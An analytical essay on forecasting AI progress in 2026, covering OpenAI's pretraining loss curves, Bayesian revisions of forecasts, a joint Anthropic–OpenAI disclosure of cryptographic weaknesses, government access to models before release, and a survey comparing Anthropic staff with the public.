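Don't Worry About the Vase points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 scored 27 points higher. Most of the progress must have come from reasoning and other training after the base model was finished. OpenAI gained about 10.8 points a year from o1 to GPT-5.2, and about 13.5 from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol. A careful reader could have noticed the difference in July, but it was too small to mean much, because the 90 percent range for GPT-5.6 Sol's score alone allows a rate of 9 to 19 points a year.

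METR also looked for a matching break in Epoch's index and its own, and found none. In a December 5 research note described by Techkoll, three METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as longer reasoning. Progress in that skill can raise test scores while loss stays flat, so a gain in one could have replaced a gain in the other. METR presents this as a possible explanation, which it has reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

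gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that people who followed OpenAI closely already knew most of what had happened from other public clues. The company was widely known to have struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then described "Spud," a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the research it had saved up, and used computing power that had been available before it had a good enough method.

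This is plausible and fits the date of the break, but gw wrote it after seeing the chart. The same clues would have fit a twofold speed-up or none at all, since executives often describe their next model as a breakthrough. Without a probability from before November 22, we can't tell how surprised gw was or should have been.

Raschka had said throughout 2025 that pretraining was not plateauing, and he welcomed OpenAI's data as support. The data support him for 2026, but OpenAI's curve was close to flat in 2025, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. He may still have been right about the industry, because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, according to METR's reading of a curve that Anthropic published on December 4. That curve also seems to steepen in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, and the two companies used different test data.

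Public scores can sometimes reveal a change inside a laboratory. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), argued in late 2026 that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled in late 2025, and that anyone could see this in Epoch's index without internal data. OpenAI's progress had sped up by a similar amount in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning. The blogger suspects that Anthropic got the same benefit from reasoning later, whereas many people credit AI agents that help build new models. The index can show that progress sped up, but identifying the cause requires evidence from inside the company.

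METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Readers can conclude that Anthropic thinks it has something worth copying. The hidden evidence isn't necessarily dramatic, though, because much of it had several plausible interpretations and the people who saw it were very uncertain about it.

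### How far should a forecaster revise?

The record should make a forecaster nearly certain that OpenAI's base models improved faster in 2026, unless the company made a serious mistake in measuring them. It is much weaker evidence of how fast AI is improving overall. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Anthropic, where he is chief science officer, found that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved its models with almost no change in loss, Techkoll reports.

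Ivanov tried to estimate this with 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026. He found that among models with equal loss, scores on Epoch's index rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year in total, so about half of the progress (52 percent, range 35 to 75) came without any improvement in loss. He isn't sure the result applies to closed models.

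A forecaster therefore can't multiply AI progress by seven. If falling loss contributed only one of the 10.8 points a year that OpenAI was gaining before 2026, multiplying that by seven would bring the total to about 17 points a year, which is consistent with the July scores. If it contributed three points, the total would be about 29, and outsiders should have seen the jump by the summer.

The forecast also depends on whether the speed-up lasts. If gw is right, part of the speed-up came from two years of saved-up research that OpenAI can use only once. Pachocki's post raised the opposite possibility, that AI could bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. Extending the steep line for several years would mean assuming that gw is wrong, based on less than one year of evidence.

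Suppose a forecaster gave a probability of 0.40 to AI capabilities growing faster in 2027 than in 2026, and she thinks OpenAI's record is twice as likely if that is true as if it is false. Her probability should rise to 0.57. The lack of a break in Epoch's index is no reason to lower it again, because she already had those scores when she chose 0.40. Another forecaster had followed the clues about Spud and was already at 0.50. The record mostly confirms what he expected, so its likelihood ratio for him is perhaps 1.3, and he also ends up at 0.57. Because their probabilities now match, asking for them in December wouldn't show which forecaster OpenAI had surprised more.

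A loss figure also doesn't show what a model can do. Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to the chart by saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. An OpenAI researcher who knew the next model's exact loss could still have been surprised by its skill at codebreaking, for example.

### The cryptography disclosure

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on December 5, 2026, disclosed that each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, but said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards for "post-quantum" cryptography, which is designed to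 withstand quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

The news reached different people in this order, although the British agency's place in it is uncertain:

| Knower | When | What they could know |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers at each company | Before they told the government | The algorithms and the methods |
| US government | Before December 5 | Whatever the companies told it |
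| Britain's cybersecurity agency | After the US briefed it | Enough to confirm the discovery |
| Readers of the National Security Agency's notice | December 2 | Sensitive networks should switch sooner |
| General public | December 5 | That the weaknesses exist, but not where |

The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that the British agency had confirmed the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use, but saw no immediate threat. The confirmation is valuable because neither company had published anything an outside mathematician could check, and both could gain from seeming to have such powerful models. The agency had no such interest, though it had learned of the discovery from the US government.

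Three days before the statement, the National Security Agency (NSA) had told operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. This public clue was ambiguous. US agencies had been urging the move for years because of quantum computers, and the NSA could have been reacting to foreign spying, slow compliance or progress in quantum hardware.

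Suppose an attentive reader thinks there is a 2 percent chance that someone has just found a serious new weakness in common cryptography. She thinks the NSA would issue such an urgent notice half the time if someone had, and 3 percent of the time otherwise. The notice should raise her probability to 25 percent. If she thinks there is an even chance that any such weakness was found by an AI company, her probability that an AI company has just found one rises from 1 percent to 13 percent. The joint statement then gives her 3.0 bits of surprise, against 6.6 for a reader who missed the notice. Even a very attentive reader couldn't have learned from the notice that two companies had made the discovery independently.

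Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) reports that the price of Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. It isn't established whether the fall began before or after the joint statement. If the price began to fall on December 2, traders may have been reacting to the NSA. A fall in the last hours before the statement would suggest a leak, while a fall just afterward would be an ordinary response to public news. Daily prices can't separate the last two possibilities, so a researcher would need the minute of publication and prices from the hours before and after it. Bitcoin is at least suitable for this analysis because it trades on weekends, when US stock exchanges are closed.

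Bloomingbit's article also relays a Financial Times report that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. That should reassure banks more than Bitcoin owners, because Bitcoin's digital signatures rely on different mathematics, based on elliptic curves. A bank's security chief or a Bitcoin trader could have read everything published by that evening without learning whether their own systems were at risk.

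### The government as an insider

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. That is much longer than most outside testers get, though a company could give less.

The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that a licensing system exists in practice. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers could not use them again until July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

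These interventions make a laboratory's launch calendar a less reliable guide. An OpenAI employee could have known the company's planned date for GPT-5.6 and still been wrong about who would get the model that day, because the decision was partly up to officials. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so a forecaster can't treat a model's absence from public discussion as a sign that no official has seen it. The government learned of the cryptography findings before the public did, but the companies may have reported them directly rather than through the framework, so this early notice isn't evidence that the framework works.

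### Why Anthropic's staff expect more than the public

People at AI companies may expect faster progress because they know things that others don't. Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap*, published on October 16, 2026, compared answers that the company's staff and US adults gave in August. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, but 91 percent of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of the public.

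These percentages are shares of people, not probabilities, and they can make a moderate disagreement look enormous. Suppose people say they expect something whenever they think it more likely than not, and the probabilities that people in each group assign to it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The average probability would then be 70 percent among the staff and 46 percent among the public.

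Private information could explain some of this difference. One might have expected staff who had seen much stronger unreleased models to rate AI's present abilities higher than the public did, unless they took the question to be about released models. But staff can also have private knowledge about the rate of progress. An employee who had watched training loss fall faster all year could agree with the public about today's models and still expect much more progress by 2030. OpenAI's record shows that laboratories can keep this kind of information private for months. But not every employee sees it, and even colleagues on neighboring teams can disagree sharply, as they did at OpenAI before the Mathematical Olympiad.

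Selection probably matters more, and it can occur without anyone having seen a secret. People who think AI will soon make great discoveries have a strong reason to join Anthropic, while those who think the technology is overrated will probably work elsewhere. Staff with strong views may also have been more willing to answer the survey.

Employees also have a financial interest in AI's success, which could make them optimistic without their noticing. Such optimism should have led them to overrate current models too, and apparently they didn't, though wishful thinking is harder to sustain about products that anyone can try.

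Informed outsiders' forecasts aren't directly comparable with those of Anthropic's staff. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and the median expert said 2050. The staff's milestone, a single great discovery, is much easier to reach, so someone could consistently agree with both forecasts. The mathematical results of the fall fit the staff's forecast better than the public's, but they are an imperfect test because there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics.

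Anthropic could learn more by asking new employees the same question on their first day, before they see anything confidential, and again a year later. If they start near 91 percent, selection explains most of the gap. If they start near 39 percent and rise faster than informed outsiders over the same year, they are probably learning something at work, although the shares they will own by then could also affect their answers.
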